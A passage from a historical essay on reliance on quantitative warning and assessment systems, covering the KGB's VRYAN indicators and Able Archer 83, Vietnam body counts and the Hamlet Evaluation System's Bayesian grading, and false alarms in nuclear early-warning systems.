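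Other political signs were officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls, and ministers arriving at work at unusual hours. In the military part, officers were to look for leave bans, nuclear bombs being moved from storage to aircraft, and two or three missile submarines leaving their base at Holy Loch, Scotland. Miles adds examples from the civil-defence and economic parts, such as blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. An earlier American list of the KGB's requirements, which the Board reproduces, includes movements of fine jewellery and rare paintings.

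According to Miles, the KGB and its allies did not settle on their list of 292 indicators, which popular accounts often mention, until 1986. That was more than two years after the NATO exercise that the list is said to have made so dangerous.

These signs were not equally informative. An order to launch missiles would be almost conclusive, but a full car park at the White House could mean a dispute over the budget. To interpret it, an analyst would need to know how often the car park fills up when nobody is planning a war. Suppose each of 292 signs appears by chance on one day in fifty, independently of the others. An average quiet day would then produce about six signs, and only about one day a year would produce none, so an officer who treated each sign as a warning would see warnings almost every day.

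The KGB's own experts saw part of this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks in August 1984 between the Stasi and General Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence. Shapkin warned the Stasi not to let the large number of indicators deceive them. He also said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might not require all the preparations in the catalogue. The number of signs could therefore be higher in a busy but harmless week than in the days before a real attack.

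Shapkin wanted to shorten the list to signs that an attacker could not avoid. He thought it was more important to get the West's own documents on preparing an attack, and the list was for when that was impossible. Mielke told him that agents were still the most important factor.

The catalogue was also ambiguous about military exercises. One entry listed unusual activity at NATO headquarters as a sign only if it was unrelated to a large command exercise. Another listed military units kept in garrisons or training areas under the pretext of an exercise. An analyst could have used the first entry to dismiss an exercise and the second to treat it as cover for an attack.

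### Reports that their authors did not believe

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, defected in 1985. Miles quotes his later statement that residencies had to report alarming information even when they were sceptical of it. The Board, which used Gordievsky as one of its sources, describes the same habit. None of the political officers who worked on VRYAN in London believed an attack was near, and two of them told the head of the residency that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the residency might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

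The Board gives several examples from 1984. In March a British newspaper reported an exercise with cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The head of the London residency had the story sent to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format the residency had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. Another report described a local campaign for blood donors. Headquarters had asked for evidence of blood drives and later praised this report as especially interesting.

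The cables usually gave no specific source and little context, so news available to anyone in Britain reached Moscow looking like secret intelligence. The officers also left out their own opinion that no attack was coming, which was probably the most useful thing they knew. Headquarters read the reports as support for its fears and asked for more, in what the Board calls a "self-reinforcing cycle". But a report of a blood drive could not help Moscow judge whether war was coming if the officer would have sent it either way.

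The pressure faded, and by the middle of 1984 KGB officers in both London and Moscow felt that the instructions had become a ritual. In January 1985 the acting head of the London residency tried to discuss VRYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with a swear word.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the best-known version of the VRYAN story, Soviet leaders wrongly believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, supports much of this version. His 2016 collection on the exercise argues that the Soviet Union was actively preparing for a surprise attack by the West and presents RYaN as a key influence on its leaders. Taylor Downing goes further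 in his book *1983*, writing that RYaN had persuaded a paranoid leadership to put its nuclear forces on maximum alert.

The actions of Soviet forces are the best evidence for a scare. According to the Board, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise, significantly more than in earlier years. Air units stopped all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces stood at ten minutes' readiness around the clock. The Board considered the scale of this reaction unparalleled.

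The Board also saw these measures as part of a longer series. In 1980 the Soviet navy began cutting the time its missile submarines needed to prepare for launch. In January 1983 the armed forces added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. In the spring of 1984 they held the most comprehensive rehearsal for nuclear war that American intelligence had ever detected. That year the Politburo also kept army trucks and soldiers away from the harvest for the first time since 1968. In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts had dismissed the idea that Soviet leaders feared an attack. The Board thought this judgment was far too confident and wanted analysts to weigh the risk of wrongly rejecting each explanation.

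Its conclusions about Able Archer itself were more cautious than those of many later writers. It stated that there was little doubt the exercise worried the Soviets, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

The Board was also inconsistent about how much the power index mattered. It called the Soviets "highly dependent on a computer model" and thought the model was probably a major influence on how their leaders saw the danger. Two pages later, it said the model's effect on the Politburo's thinking was unclear. It found no apparent link between the model and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the results. The Board based its case for dependence partly on a guess that a number from a computer might have impressed the top leaders, because almost all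 of them had trained as engineers.

The military measures do not prove that the index influenced Soviet decisions, because the armed forces had other reasons to take them. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to deploy in West Germany would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes. That was reason enough for a commander to want submarines and bombers to be able to react faster, even without an index of national power.

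Miles argues that Soviet leaders took Able Archer calmly. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew what kind of exercise it was, and an East German report described much of the scenario in advance. The report added that the scenario's move to nuclear war served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise an order to release weapons.

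Miles also notes that the Politburo held an emergency meeting on 2 September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but that its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise had never come before the Politburo. Miles adds that the General Staff quickly accepted a duty officer's judgement that a satellite warning in September was false, which he thinks people who expected an attack would have been unlikely to do.

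Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of it comes from interviews that Soviet officials gave years later, when they had reason to say they had been calm. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but the Board quotes him as saying in 1984 that it was. The KGB's archives remain largely closed. The dates are also uncertain. Miles considers it significant that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, because a real attack would have been easiest to hide then. But the Board says the halt in flights lasted until 10 November, and elsewhere in his article Miles dates the part of the exercise involving nuclear use to 7 to 11 November.

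Miles is more convincing when he says that claims of a near-war depend heavily on Gordievsky, who recalled an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. No copy has turned up in the archives. But the Board's record of Soviet military activity does not come from Gordievsky. Leonard Perroots, then responsible for intelligence at the US Air Force's European command, saw the increased alert himself and advised against raising American readiness in response. Miles accepts that some units took special steps, but attributes them to the usual practice of responding to an opponent's exercise and to the Soviet national holiday on 7 November.

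Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account of RYaN but doubts whether Able Archer was a good test of how stable the nuclear balance was. He asks how dangerous conditions had become by 1983 (the "kindling") and how provocative the exercise was (the "match"). The Warsaw Pact knew the exercise well, so its calm response does not show that leaders would have stayed calm in a more ambiguous crisis. Torigian also argues that the scare influenced Reagan, who came to believe that the Soviets had feared an attack and sought a more stable relationship with Moscow partly for that reason.

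Parts of the Soviet armed forces were probably on unusually high alert in November 1983, but there is no good evidence that the Politburo considered striking first. Nobody has shown that a VRYAN computer caused the alert.

### Two accounts of one name

Miles mainly argues that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB had placed it in an institute, where scientists were studying how computers might analyse many kinds of intelligence at once. In October, a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be made. East German officials expected little from the project because they had seen that earlier attempts to use computers in intelligence work had failed.

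Stasi records from the following year fit this account. Wolf noted that the KGB had set up a new division for RYaN only in July 1984. It had set aside 300 posts for the work, 50 of them in the new division, and was still deciding how to structure the division. About 15 people would monitor the indicators around the clock.

This is strong evidence that no indicator computer raised the alarm during Able Archer. But an indicator search was under way, since residencies already had their instructions by February 1983 and officers were sending reports. The evidence also doesn't deal directly with the power index. Miles criticises the Board's account of RYaN but never discusses the scale of 100 or its thresholds, so the two sides are largely describing different things.

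| | Power index | Indicator search |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Mid-1970s | 1981–82 |
| Material | 40,000 weighted elements, including state economic data | Signs that officers and agents could observe |
| Question | How strong is the Soviet Union compared with the United States? | Is an attack coming soon? |
| Main evidence | The Board, from sources that are mostly secret | KGB and Stasi documents, Gordievsky, the Board |

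The KGB may have run an index from the 1970s and later used the same name for a separate warning project. The differences in date and material support this. Alternatively, the Board's sources may have described a plan or a modest experiment as if it were a finished system. The Stasi note gives some reason to suspect this, because it does not mention an existing program that had been sending the Politburo monthly results for years, even though Shapkin spoke at length about computers and warned that such projects could fail without a realistic design and compatible software. He may have kept quiet about the program because the index used secret Soviet economic data and the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services did not always trust one another.

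The Board does not describe the program consistently either. In its summary, the model was meant to warn when Soviet weakness might justify a pre-emptive Soviet attack. In the main text, the model's main function was to identify situations that might tempt the United States to attack. When discussing American simulations, the Board treats the model as one that could have calculated how many warheads would survive. A single large program might have done all of this, but the Board had not seen it. Independent sources do agree on parts of the indicator side. For example, the new unit of 50 KGB officers appears in both Wolf's note and the Board's report.

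The evidence of over-reliance on the power index is therefore weak. Its premise was unsound and its thresholds were more precise than any evidence could justify, but only the Board says it was used regularly, and no known decision depended on it. The evidence of over-reliance on the indicator search is stronger. KGB headquarters gave weight to reports that its officers sent but did not believe, when it could have asked them what they thought. Even so, the clearest effect of the search was a demand for more reports.

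### VRYAN as a warning about military AI

Some writers now use VRYAN as a warning about artificial intelligence in military decisions. The evidence does not support using it to argue that a computer nearly started a nuclear war in 1983. The indicator computer was unfinished, and nobody has connected the power index with the alert. As far as anyone knows, neither system resembled modern AI. The Board describes a large weighted database, and the indicator search depended mainly on people reading newspapers, watching buildings and sending cables.

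The index shows how a model can hide an assumption about an enemy, in this case that strength is a sign of hostile intent. A Politburo member who saw the number 45 could have asked for better economic data, but that data would not have shown whether the Americans wanted to attack. The designers of an AI system that ranks threats by an opponent's capabilities could make the same mistake.

A better computer would not have solved the problem with the London cables. The Greenham Common story reached Moscow without its source or the doubts of the officers who sent it. A program that combined it with hundreds of similar reports could have processed them all correctly and still shown a growing danger, because the officers had left out the evidence against it.

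## Progress scores in Vietnam: body counts and the Hamlet Evaluation System

In the Vietnam War, US commanders counted enemy dead to judge whether they were winning, and planners used a computer's security scores to help choose where to bomb. The United States used these numbers much more directly than the KGB used its index of national power, on which no known decision depended.

President Lyndon Johnson sent about 200,000 troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to defend its government against the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency, and the North Vietnamese army that supported it. The American force peaked at over half a million in 1969 and withdrew in January 1973. In earlier wars, commanders could follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army measured its progress in Vietnam, contrasts the war with Normandy in 1944, where officers could count captured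 hedgerows. Vietnam had no front line, and occupying ground no longer showed that an army was winning.

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense from 1961 to February 1968, wanted to answer the question with statistics instead. He had worked in statistical control for the Army Air Forces during the Second World War and then at the Ford Motor Company. He made systems analysis, a successor to wartime operations research, central to the Pentagon's work. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of such assessments, lists three main methods from his time: body counts, the Hamlet Evaluation System and a series of statistical studies, the Southeast Asia Analysis Reports.

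### The crossover point

At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the commander of American forces in Vietnam, his goals for the year. He was to increase the share of the population living in secure areas, deny more bases to the Viet Cong, and pacify the most important districts (bring them under government control). He was also to wear down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. According to Daddis, Westmoreland believed that this last goal, attrition, had to come before the others.

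Attrition was supposed to lead to a "crossover point". Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, an economic study of American strategy in Vietnam, define this as the point where Viet Cong deaths and defections exceeded new recruits. The United States had to reach it in a way that would last as American troops went home. The arithmetic is simple:

N<sub>2</sub> = N<sub>1</sub> + R − L

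N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> are the enemy's strength at the start and end of a month, R is the number of recruits and reinforcements, and L is the number of losses. In a hypothetical example, the enemy has 200,000 soldiers and gains 8,000 a month. If it loses 6,000 a month, it grows by 2,000 a month. If it loses 9,000, it has passed the crossover point and shrinks by 1,000 a month. At that rate, it would still take more than eight years to shrink by half.

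The Americans could only guess at R, so they concentrated on L, and the body count became a proxy measure of progress. The count had to be very accurate because the outcome depended on a small difference between R and L, which were both large. If units report 9,000 enemy dead but a third of these are civilians or invented, the true loss is 6,000, and a growing army can appear to be shrinking.

The theory also treated recruitment as if it had nothing to do with the killing. Dell and Querubin describe interviews that RAND held with 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners between 1964 and 1968. Volunteers were significantly more likely than forced draftees to report grievances against the government, such as the killing of a relative by its forces. Suppose that each enemy death, with the civilian deaths that accompany it, brings in k new volunteers, on top of R<sub>0</sub> recruits who would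 have come anyway. The crossover point is then

L = R<sub>0</sub> / (1 − k)

With 8,000 recruits a month and k at 0.25, the Americans would have to inflict about 10,700 losses a month instead of 8,000. If k reached 1, they could not get to the crossover point however many losses they inflicted.

### Why the counts were unreliable

After a fight, soldiers counted the bodies they could reach and often estimated the rest. Their superiors could rarely check the figure. Many Viet Cong were part-time fighters who lived in their own villages, so soldiers could easily report a dead farmer as a guerrilla. The rules of engagement made such mistakes more likely, because American troops could shoot at anyone in "free-fire zones". South Vietnamese officials were supposed to warn civilians to leave these areas first, but investigators in an internal American inquiry doubted that the warnings were effective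 or thorough.

Officers also had personal reasons to report high numbers. A battalion commander typically had about six months to make his reputation, and his superiors compared units by their body counts. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 61 per cent said that units often inflated the count. Dell and Querubin report that only 19 per cent in the same survey said that troops had carefully followed the rules of engagement before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the body count encouraged soldiers to break those rules and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. Dell and Querubin also cite research by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that similar incentives led to civilian deaths in Colombia.

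Body counts were hard to interpret. In one operation from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only about 750 weapons. The gap is too wide to explain without many civilian deaths, invented deaths or both, even though guerrillas carry away the weapons of their dead and some of the dead may have been unarmed porters. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, had pressed his units for high counts, and the Army promoted him in 1969.

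An accurate body count could also mislead. In Operation Attleboro, from September to November 1966, American aircraft flew more than 1,600 sorties and dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance near the Cambodian border. On 6 November alone, the Americans claimed 170 enemy casualties against one American killed and 23 wounded. General William DePuy, who had taken control of the fighting, was very satisfied with the results. Daddis uses the operation to show that such gains were short-lived. The Viet Cong drew their strength from bases inside Cambodia and from a political organisation in the villages, and killing soldiers in the jungle did little damage to either.

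The Army had many measures of progress besides the body count, and Daddis rejects the common claim that it used body counts alone to decide whether it was winning. The other measures included the number of days battalions spent on operations, the ratio of American to enemy deaths and the amount of ammunition fired. Some of these were worse than the body count because they measured only effort. A unit could fire more shells without hitting anything. The Air Force's favourite measures, sorties flown and tonnage dropped, had the same weakness.

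### Doubts in Washington

McNamara's own Systems Analysis office made a strong argument against attrition. Its analysts studied detailed accounts of 56 firefights from 1966 and judged that in 47 of them the enemy had knowingly chosen to stand and fight. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, who headed the office, responded to the request for more troops by telling McNamara that if the enemy usually decided when to fight, it also controlled its losses. It could probably hold them to about 2,000 a week however many soldiers the United States sent. In the equation, this meant the enemy could choose L and had good reason to keep it below R.

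Officials at the CIA had doubts even earlier. According to the journalist David Halberstam, Desmond FitzGerald, who was briefing McNamara every week, told McNamara in 1964 that most of the statistics were meaningless. In Halberstam's account, McNamara nodded and never asked him for another briefing. In August 1966 the agency completed a long study of the Vietnamese communists' will to persist. It concluded that their losses were not heavy enough to make them stop fighting and that planned American operations were unlikely to change this soon.

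McNamara came to doubt that the United States could win by military means long before he left office. Daddis quotes an exchange from a White House meeting on 18 December 1965, in which Johnson asked McNamara whether victory was uncertain whatever the military did. McNamara agreed and added, "We have been too optimistic." Seven weeks later, he helped set the attrition goal in Honolulu. In October 1966 he told Johnson that the enemy could apparently more than replace its losses. In November 1967 he recommended holding American troop numbers steady and halting the bombing of North Vietnam.

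This makes it hard to blame the escalation on misplaced trust in the body count. The count gave commanders like DePuy reason to think their operations were working, though they had better evidence by 1967. But President Johnson heard serious doubts from the man most closely associated with the statistics, and the war kept growing. Johnson's advisers also had arguments for escalating that did not depend on any measure of success. McGeorge Bundy, his National Security Adviser, told him that bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would "damp down the charge" that the administration had not done everything it could.

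### Grading the hamlets

In October 1966, the same month he told Johnson that attrition was not working, McNamara asked the CIA for a better way to measure progress in the countryside. Belcher writes in *Sensing, Territory, Population* that McNamara had been impressed by a paper-based system of the US Marines, which covered "intangible" matters such as villagers' attitudes to the government. He wanted something similar for every hamlet, a small settlement within a Vietnamese village. Young (2017) writes in *Computing War Narratives* that the CIA received the task on a Monday and McNamara approved its proposal that Friday.

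The Hamlet Evaluation System was operating throughout South Vietnam by the spring of 1967, and officials were soon presenting its results to the press. Each month, American district advisers, who worked alongside South Vietnamese officials, answered 18 questions about every hamlet, choosing from up to five answers per question. The hamlet then received a grade from A, the most secure, to E. The system covered more than 12,000 hamlets and produced about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month. A hamlet could have 50 inhabitants or 20,000, so one grade could describe a few houses or a whole urban district.

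The grades depended on what villagers told Vietnamese officials and what those officials told an adviser, who usually knew little Vietnamese and had to turn what he heard into one of the answers on his form. Belcher believes the designers of such systems hoped numbers would reduce the effect of American prejudice. G. C. Hickey had found in a 1965 RAND report that many advisers thought their Vietnamese counterparts lazy or devious. Even if a standard form kept an adviser from writing down such an opinion, the opinion could still influence his answers.

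Critics have often accused advisers of inflating the grades. David Donovan, who saw the work firsthand, wrote in his memoir that overworked advisers rushed it or left it to subordinates, and that they raised their answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common but doubt that inflation was widespread, because the scores tended to fall between 1969 and 1973. That decline is fair evidence about the later years but weak evidence about 1967, when advisers were grading hamlets by their own impressions and officials in Washington were eager for good news.

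Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' ratings did not always match actual conditions, and the government hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective version. But South Vietnam had no reliable census, and Belcher notes that such systems were the only comprehensive record of how many people lived in the countryside and where. Officials who ignored the original grades might have had little except anecdotes to use instead.

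### From 169 questions to one letter

The revised system began in July 1969, more than a year after McNamara had left the Pentagon. Advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions on security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly. A mainframe computer then calculated the grade, which advisers had previously chosen themselves. Dell and Querubin later reconstructed the procedure from documents and data tapes.

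Most of the questions belonged to one or more of 19 submodels, each on a particular subject. For each submodel, the computer began with a flat prior, meaning that it gave a hamlet an equal chance of being in each of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then updated these chances using Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For this it needed to know how likely each answer was in each class of hamlet. In symbols,

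P(class | answers) ∝ P(class) × P(answer 1 | class) × P(answer 2 | class) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the computer had to divide the results by their total to make the five chances add up to 1. It then gave class A five points, B four, C three, D two and E one, worked out the hamlet's expected score, and rounded it to the nearest whole number.

For example, in an invented submodel with two questions, an adviser reports that no guerrillas entered the hamlet this month and that its chief sleeps at home. The second and third columns give the probability of each answer in each class. The prior is the same for all five classes, so it cancels out.

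| Class | No guerrillas | Chief sleeps at home | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 points) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.589 |
| B (4 points) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.336 |
| C (3 points) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.056 |
| D (2 points) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| E (1 point) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The expected score is (5 × 0.589) + (4 × 0.336) + (3 × 0.056) + (2 × 0.009) + (1 × 0.009), or about 4.49. The computer rounds it to 4, which is a B. If the designers had thought chiefs in very secure hamlets slept at home 75 per cent of the time instead of 70, the same answers would give an expected score of about 4.51, which rounds to 5, an A.

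The real probabilities for the Bayesian processor came from a survey of selected officers in the field. Their answers varied widely. The designers discarded any that were more than two standard deviations from the average, and averaged the rest. This produced a single figure for each entry, but the computer had no record of how much the officers had disagreed. A sensitivity analysis could have shown how many hamlets would change class if the figures had come from a different group of officers.

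The prior and the multiplication were questionable too. A flat prior treats A and E hamlets as equally common before any evidence, although few hamlets in the system scored near the bottom. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent within each class. If the chief sleeps at home because no guerrillas have come, the answers about the chief and the guerrillas are largely one piece of evidence, which the computer counts twice.

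The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. It combined two scores by averaging them and rounding down. Rounding twice could put hamlets in the wrong order. For example, a hamlet with expected scores of 4.90 and 4.49 has a higher average than one with 4.51 on both. But the first hamlet's scores round to 5 and 4, which combine to a 4, or B, while the second's round to two 5s, and it gets an A. Military planners saw only the final grade for each hamlet, because the computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores.

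Dell and Querubin still found that large changes in the score were strongly correlated with changes in security. But the distinction between a hamlet that barely received an A and one that just missed it was almost meaningless.

### What the rounding did

Air Force planners considered a hamlet's security grade, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, when they assigned air strikes. Commanders planned most strikes in South Vietnam in advance, under a fixed quota of missions, and over half were not responses to fresh intelligence. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to assign a mission, but the military shortened this procedure as the air war grew.

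This gave Dell and Querubin a natural experiment, in which chance sorts cases roughly as a researcher would by drawing lots. Two hamlets with scores of 4.4999 and 4.5001 are practically the same, but the first received the worse grade. If air strikes then became more common around the first, the grade was the likely reason. To find such pairs, they needed the unrounded scores. The advisers' answers had survived on tapes that lawyers subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM, and the officers' probabilities were found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. With both, they could reproduce every rounded score in the records.

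A score just below a threshold increased the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter. The average share was 28 per cent. Over the remaining period until the American withdrawal, the increase was 4.4 points. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had been alike beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners, falling below a threshold had no effect, so the planners were responding to the grade itself when they received it.

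To estimate the effect of the extra bombing, Dell and Querubin in effect divided the difference in outcomes at the threshold by the difference in bombing. For active guerrilla squads in villages, the result was 1.03. The average hamlet was bombed in 26 per cent of months, so a rise from no bombing to the average amount increased the chance that a village had an active squad by 1.03 × 0.26, or about 27 percentage points. They calculated other effects in the same way.

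| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Active guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack during a month | 16% | +9 |
| Village government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |

The figure for guerrilla squads is especially informative because their members were local people. A rise in attacks could be due to fighters moving in from elsewhere, but a new squad of villagers is harder to explain that way.

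The bombing also affected later grades. A hamlet that fell just below a threshold received more bombs in the next quarter. Its security got worse, so the advisers reported worse conditions, the computer gave it a lower score, and planners were more likely to bomb it again. A planner who followed the hamlet's grades over a year would have seen it prove as dangerous as its first bad grade suggested, and might have trusted the system more.

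The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The threshold changed the share of months with bombing by only 4.4 points, but the estimates in the table are for a change of 26 points, so they assume that the effect grows in proportion. The standard error for guerrilla squads implies a range of roughly 5 to 49 points, and the estimate for attacks is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The direction of the results is more certain, because South Vietnamese opinion surveys and American military records showed a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that advisers invented the changes to make bombing look necessary.

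The experiment also covers only part of the air war. It measures the effect of bombing on hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly worse grade, not on places where they had good intelligence about an important target. About four fifths of the hamlets in the comparison were near the thresholds between A and B or between B and C, and only 3 per cent were near the threshold between D and E. Advisers collected no data in hamlets under Viet Cong control. Dell and Querubin looked for effects on neighbouring places and found little, but their method cannot show how the war would have gone without bombing.

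The evidence about reliance on the grades is unusually good. The grades were in regular use, they were more precise than the officers' guesses could justify, and they changed where bombs fell. The answers behind each grade were stored on tape, but the computer calculated a finer score and then discarded it. Planners who gave weight to a difference in grade between two nearly identical hamlets were over-relying on the system, although few could have known how close the two scores were.

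The planners' larger mistake was assuming that bombing near a village would weaken the guerrillas there, and better scores would not have corrected it. A low grade was a reasonable indicator of where to find guerrillas, but neither the 169 questions nor the officers' survey tested whether bombing weakened them. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on both sides of a boundary between military regions. The Army relied on heavy firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other put small units into villages and supported development projects. Hamlets on the Marines' side had fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their inhabitants thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the two services may explain part of these results.

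### The "McNamara fallacy"

People often use Vietnam as the standard example of the "McNamara fallacy", relying on what can be measured and ignoring everything else. The name comes from Daniel Yankelovich, an American social researcher. Many people quote his description from *Corporate Priorities* (1972), as Stavrow does in *The McNamara Fallacy*. Yankelovich had already used it in "The New Odds", a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. He was speaking about marketing, and warned companies about strategies that depended too much on numbers. Zornow's *The Meaning of Marketing* (1971), a record of another speech to the club on the same day, supports that date.

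Yankelovich described four steps that people take when they apply McNamara's discipline "too literally". They measure whatever is easy to measure, disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that what they cannot easily measure is unimportant, and finally say that it does not exist. He called the last step "suicide". He also praised the method's strengths.

Two stories about McNamara fit this description closely. In one, set in early 1962, General Edward Lansdale told him to add an "x-factor" to his list of measures for the war. McNamara wrote it down in pencil and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary people in the countryside, McNamara erased it and said he could not measure it. In the other, told by Halberstam, a Marine colonel briefing McNamara in Da Nang in 1965 noticed that he was not taking it in and began to put everything into numbers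 and percentages. McNamara later called the colonel one of the finest officers he had ever met. Both stories were published after the war had gone badly, by writers critical of how Washington had run it, but they agree with FitzGerald's experience of McNamara's briefings.

McNamara's later conduct fits much less well. He asked for the hamlet system partly because the Marines' version covered villagers' attitudes, which he is supposed to have erased from his list. He may have been taking the second of Yankelovich's steps, giving an arbitrary number to something hard to measure, but he was not denying that attitudes existed. By December 1965 he no longer believed that military success was assured, whatever the figures showed. His analysts then used other numbers to challenge the body count, by counting which side had chosen to fight. Mushen and Schroden write that by the end of the war defence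 leaders had dismissed the whole assessment process as useless. That judgement would have discarded Enthoven's firefight study along with the body count.

The fallacy fairly describes McNamara's habits in the early 1960s and those of commanders who took a high body count as proof of progress. It does not explain why he kept helping to run a war that he doubted the United States could win. The clearest example of giving an arbitrary number to something hard to measure came after he left, when the designers of the revised hamlet system averaged officers' conflicting guesses and fed the result into a computer.

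## False alarms from nuclear early-warning systems

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missiles in flight and alerts a country's leaders. The officers who watch for an attack have minutes to judge a warning. The American and Soviet systems both gave false alarms during the Cold War. In the best-documented cases the officers on duty did not believe them, so it is not obvious that anyone trusted these systems too much.

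### From a sensor to the president

By 1980 the American system relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors and compared it with the heat of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars then looked for the missiles themselves. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this cross-check a critical feature of the design. The two sensors respond to different physical effects, so the same thing is less likely to cause false readings in both.

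Other sources of heat, in the air or on the ground, can look like a launch. The designers had to choose a detection threshold, the degree of resemblance that triggers a report. The satellites may miss a missile if the threshold is too strict, and they overwhelm the officers with irrelevant reports if it is too loose.

Reports went to four command posts: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command in Nebraska; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference, which had three levels.

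1. In a missile display conference, duty officers decided whether the data showed a threat.
2. In a threat assessment conference, more senior people joined, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commanders took the first steps to protect their forces.
3. A missile attack conference brought in the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever called one.

All of this had to happen within a missile's flight time. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a declassified history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, estimates how much warning each type of sensor could give.

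| Event | Minutes before impact |
|---|---|
| Launch of a missile from the Soviet Union | About 30 |
| Detection by satellite | Up to about 27 |
| Detection by the northern radars | About 15 |
| Detection by coastal radars of a missile from a submarine | 3 to 7 |

The president's share of this time is less certain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated it at three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) suggests perhaps ten. Waiting for the northern radars to confirm a satellite report takes about 12 of the 27 minutes. If the president then takes ten, five remain for the conferences and for sending orders. A missile from a submarine near the coast could land before the president decided, and it might destroy a command post.

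### Why almost every alarm is false

Even an excellent sensor gives mostly false alarms if attacks are very rare. Suppose that an attack comes on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. With b as the base rate, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, Bayes's rule gives

P(attack | alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

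= (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

In a million days there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them but would also give 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

A second sensor that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently would greatly reduce false alarms. If officers believe an alarm only when both sensors agree, they detect 98 of the 100 attacks, one fewer than with a single sensor. They face about 100 false alarms, because both sensors give a false alarm on only one quiet day in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). An alarm from both is therefore real about half the time.

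The second sensor is just as useful when it gives no alarm. If the first sensor gives an alarm and the second is working normally but shows nothing, the two readings cancel out in this example, and the chance of an attack returns to 1 in 10,000.

This gain depends on the sensors being independent. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a computer that feeds both displays, the computer makes both sensors appear to report an attack on one quiet day in 1,000.

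| Arrangement | Attacks detected in a million days | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
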